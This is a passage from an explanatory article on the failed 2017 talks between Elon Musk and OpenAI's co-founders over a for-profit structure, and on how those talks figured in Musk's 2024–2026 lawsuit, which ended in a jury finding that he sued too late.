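Musk had stopped his regular donations well before he threatened to. The last $5 million instalment was from May, and by late August Birchall was withholding the next one with Musk's approval.

According to AIChief's *We are now hearing about the pause in quarterly donations*, the jury saw an e-mail in which Birchall explained why the payment was paused. It was ready to go out when he heard that Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever they would get no more money until they agreed on "the right path moving forward". OpenAI's March 2024 statement, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, was therefore right that Musk withheld funding in the middle of the discussions. Until 20 September, his condition for resuming it was that Brockman and Sutskever agree with him on the way forward. He then required them to commit to staying instead. He kept paying for OpenAI's office space throughout.

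The pause left OpenAI short of money. *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* reports Altman's testimony that they were running it "on a shoestring" with "an extremely short runway of cash". OpenAI says that Reid Hoffman covered the shortfall, but not how much he gave. Big Think describes a conversation after Musk had left the company, in which Altman told Hoffman that "Elon is cutting off his support" and Hoffman committed another $10 million, enough to replace two of Musk's quarterly payments. The word "another" implies that Hoffman had given before, so he may well have helped both during the talks and afterwards.

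### Why the talks failed

OpenAI says the negotiations ended because it refused to give Musk full control. Control was Brockman and Sutskever's main objection. They conceded on equity, and they nearly dropped their objection to his control before returning to it. But instead of refusing outright, they asked all four founders to meet that same day to work through the problem. Musk then ended the talks without answering any of their arguments.

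If Musk really expected to give up control within a few years, he could have offered to put a date in writing. Without a written limit, the others had to rely on his word. He may not have wanted to commit while so much about the company was uncertain, which would be normal for someone about to put up most of the money.

Distrust better explains why he did not even try. Musk thought he had a deal, and then two of the people he had made it with told him that they had been hiding their real views. Their admission supports his testimony that they "were frankly not being entirely honest with me". His broader account is harder to accept, because he also told the jury that the talks about a for-profit were mere "brainstorming", Bloomberg reported. If so, the others had no agreement to go back on. He had also registered a company for the purpose five days before the talks collapsed.

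Musk would have owned most of the company under negotiation, so his fear of paying for somebody else's start-up makes sense only if Brockman and Sutskever were planning one without him. Brockman's journal partly supports that fear, though Musk had not seen it. But the two men were asking to keep working with him, and within two days they had told Zilis they would stay with the nonprofit.

The founders had fought hard over shares, but nobody argued about percentages on 20 September. Brockman and Sutskever had kept quiet about control until the last moment because they were satisfied with their equity. As a result, Musk heard their most serious objection when he thought the bargaining was almost over.

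## What followed, and what the court case settled

After the talks collapsed, Brockman and Sutskever chose to continue with the nonprofit. Musk wanted a commitment from them, but nobody had yet said what it would involve.

### Musk's conditions for the nonprofit

In early October, according to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to give him two more seats on the nonprofit's board, agree not to quit for some period, and sign a non-solicit agreement. The last two conditions follow from his fear of paying for somebody else's start-up. The board seats have less to do with that fear and would have given him more power over the nonprofit just after the others had balked at giving him control of a for-profit company.

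Brockman and Sutskever considered the terms but never accepted them. They doubted that the nonprofit could raise enough money, and they worried that Musk could start a competitor while they were bound to stay. They also asked Zilis whether a B-corp with Musk was still possible. She said he had told her it could be, but not for six to nine months, because he needed to concentrate on producing Tesla's Model 3. If that is right, Musk had not permanently given up on a for-profit when he said "Discussions are over."

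OpenAI wrote this account more than eight years later, during the lawsuit, and published no messages from October to support it. But the account is consistent with the guarantee to stay that Zilis had mentioned to Musk on 22 September.

### Brockman's notes of 6 November

Brockman's notes of 6 November cover a conversation with Altman and Sutskever, a breakfast with Sutskever, and a meeting with Musk. They later became Exhibit 161 at the trial. Musk's lawyers quoted several lines from them to argue that his co-founders "secretly had other plans":

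- "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp"
- "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie"
- Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end"
- "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and converting it to a B-corp without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt"

OpenAI answered by publishing more of the text. Sutskever had said he had "some pref for b-corp" but could be happy in the nonprofit. After the line about truly wanting the B-corp, Brockman added that they also wanted to get back to work and that it wasn't clear how to get there. He ranked a B-corp with an appropriate control structure first, a nonprofit with lots of funding second, and quitting to do their own thing third. They preferred the nonprofit to joining Tesla. OpenAI says nobody told Musk they had accepted his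 October terms, and that they did not hide their preference for a B-corp from him or his staff.

The line about a lie is better evidence for OpenAI than for Musk. Brockman was working out what he could honestly say, and he then drafted an alternative: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* says that Brockman wrote the entry partly before and partly after meeting Musk, and this passage reads like preparation. Fortune (2026) places the line after a meeting at which Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, which makes it look like a confession.

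The line about Musk's story is harder for OpenAI to explain. Brockman was imagining what would happen if they turned the nonprofit into a for-profit after "a very nasty fight", not describing something they had already done. But he thought Musk would be right to say they had not been honest about "still wanting to do the for profit just without him". It is hard to see why Brockman would have thought this if Musk already knew what they wanted. Musk may have known that they liked the B-corp but not that they wanted one without him. In the same entry, Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out".

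Brockman and Sutskever were then considering removing Musk from the board, and *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* links the disputed lines to that discussion. They did not remove him. The entry records Sutskever's feeling that they "morally should not be kicking elon out" and should try to make the nonprofit work.

Brockman's "morally bankrupt" line dates from after the meeting with Musk, which had gone well. Musk doubted that the others could raise the money but supported their trying, and offered to reduce his title if that would attract donors. Brockman was giving a reason not to convert the nonprofit behind Musk's back. Musk's lawyers could fairly reply that OpenAI did create a for-profit without him 16 months later, after he had left.

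At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned Brockman in detail about the period so that he could put his entries in context, Piedmont Exedra reported. He called them "very deeply personal writings that were never meant for the world to see", according to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*.

### What the others told Musk

Musk's co-founders could have misled him about their plans even if nobody accepted his October terms. In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. Her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* lists what they told him. Altman wrote in September that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and told Zilis he was "great with keeping non-profit". The order also says that Brockman assured Musk, in an e-mail to Zilis, that he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". Bloomberg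 Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* instead describes an e-mail from Zilis passing this on to Musk, so the wording may be hers.

According to Brockman's own notes, they said at the November meeting that they "wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there". On 31 January 2018 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit". These statements would have led most people to expect that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit for a while, but none of them is a promise that it always would. The January e-mail also gave Musk some warning, because in it Brockman described investors' interest and said that Altman was working on a new fundraising structure.

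The most damaging entry for OpenAI may be one Brockman wrote a few days after the November meeting. Under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that "we've been thinking that maybe we should flip to a for profit". The judge quoted it, but OpenAI left it out of its January 2026 post. The word "maybe" suggests they had not decided, but they were already considering an alternative just after telling Musk they would raise money in the nonprofit.

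The fundraising they had promised to try was daunting. Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need up to $150 million in 2018, more than it received in donations from 2016 through 2020.

### Tesla, and Musk's exit

Musk meanwhile argued for merging OpenAI into Tesla, which OpenAI says would have given it a billion-dollar budget right away. The others didn't want to work at Tesla. In January 2018, by OpenAI's account, he briefly backed a plan to raise $10 billion by selling a new cryptocurrency, but on 31 January he rejected it and wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He resigned from the board on 20 February and told the staff he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

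For several years the public had a later date for Musk's bid for control. In March 2023 the news site Semafor reported, in *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI*, that he had tried to take over in early 2018. According to the documents, he demanded a majority stake months earlier, in August and September 2017. Semafor's date does fit the proposal to put OpenAI inside Tesla, which Musk ran. Its sources may have merged the two episodes or known only about the second.

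### How the documents came out

OpenAI released the first batch of e-mails in March 2024, shortly after Musk first sued in a California state court. It published many more in December 2024, while he was asking a federal judge to block its restructuring. The third post, with the longer extracts from Brockman's notes, appeared on 16 January 2026. The judge's order sending the case to trial was issued the day before, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026).

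Both sides quoted selectively. OpenAI chose documents about what Musk had asked for, such as the texts on his equity and his e-mail about board seats. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's private notes about money and about Musk, and OpenAI published its own extracts from the notes only after that. The exhibits from the trial in April and May 2026 make both sides' quotations easier to check. A collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, lists many of these exhibits with the side that introduced each one. On 29 April, for example, OpenAI's lawyers introduced Musk's 2015 e-mail recommending a C corp.

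### Why the talks mattered in court

Musk dropped his state lawsuit in June 2024, the day before a hearing, and sued again in federal court that August. He eventually made 26 claims. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them, and Musk abandoned the claim that the founders had an implied contract. In January 2026 she sent four claims against OpenAI to trial: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. Fortune (2026) reported that she let Musk narrow the case to two claims just before the trial. These were probably breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which match his later complaint that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity". He wanted up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, Altman and Brockman removed from their jobs, and OpenAI returned to nonprofit status.

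A charitable trust exists when someone gives money for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient must use it for that purpose. Musk said he had given his money on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that the gifts were for its general purposes and carried no such conditions. It also argued that Musk had no right to sue, because he gave through intermediaries that legally owned the money before passing it on. Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument and left the dispute over conditions for trial.

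The 2017 talks helped OpenAI on this point. Musk had asked for a majority of the shares in its for-profit successor, which he probably would not have done if he had insisted that OpenAI stay a nonprofit. When Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block OpenAI's restructuring, she noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She called the question of whether a charitable trust existed "a toss-up".

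But the talks were weaker evidence against his allegation of fraud. Musk said that the others had falsely reassured him after the talks collapsed, and someone who wanted a for-profit in early September could still be deceived later about whether one was coming. Under California law, making a promise without intending to keep it can be fraud. This claim was difficult for Musk because he had made most of his donations before the alleged reassurances. Only about a quarter of his total (author's arithmetic) came after he left the board, all of it for rent.

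### The deadline

The talks also affected whether Musk had sued in time. In California, a fraud claim must be filed within three years of when the victim discovered the facts or should have discovered them. Musk sued in August 2024, so according to the January order, his fraud claim would be too late if he knew or should have known the facts before August 2021. His unjust enrichment claim had a two-year limit.

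OpenAI pointed to Musk's testimony that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled". It also pointed to later warnings. Altman sent him draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk didn't answer either message, but when the news came out he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the subsidiary. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", which had invested $1 billion the year before.

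Musk's lawyers answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him little. Altman described the subsidiary as a "capped-profit" company whose investors "should never expect a profit", although the cap was more than $250 billion. The judge found no evidence that Altman told Musk the details of the cap, or told him that the nonprofit had moved substantially all of its intellectual property and staff into the subsidiary. Musk said he discovered the full extent of the changes only in 2023.

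Musk needed the jury to believe that his co-founders had been untrustworthy in 2017, and he testified that he started losing confidence in Altman and Brockman during that year's negotiations, Bloomberg reported. But the earlier he became suspicious, the easier it was for OpenAI to argue that he should have investigated and sued years before he did. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in January that a suspicion in 2017 did not settle whether he had sued too late, partly because the others had reassured him afterwards, and she left that question to the jury.

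### The verdict and the appeal

A jury of nine deliberated for two hours on 18 May 2026 and found that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, so the decision was up to Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted its finding the same day. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot". The claim against Microsoft also failed.

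The verdict form in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline. They did not decide whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI broke one, or whether anyone was unjustly enriched. The Decoder also suggests that the jury was persuaded by OpenAI's argument that Musk had proposed a for-profit himself. It may have been, but the form doesn't show this, because the jurors could answer the deadline questions without deciding what he wanted in 2017.

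Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He was right that the court had not ruled on the merits. According to The American Bazaar, he also said that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it", but the jury made no such finding. To get a ruling on that accusation, he would first have to overturn the finding that he sued too late.
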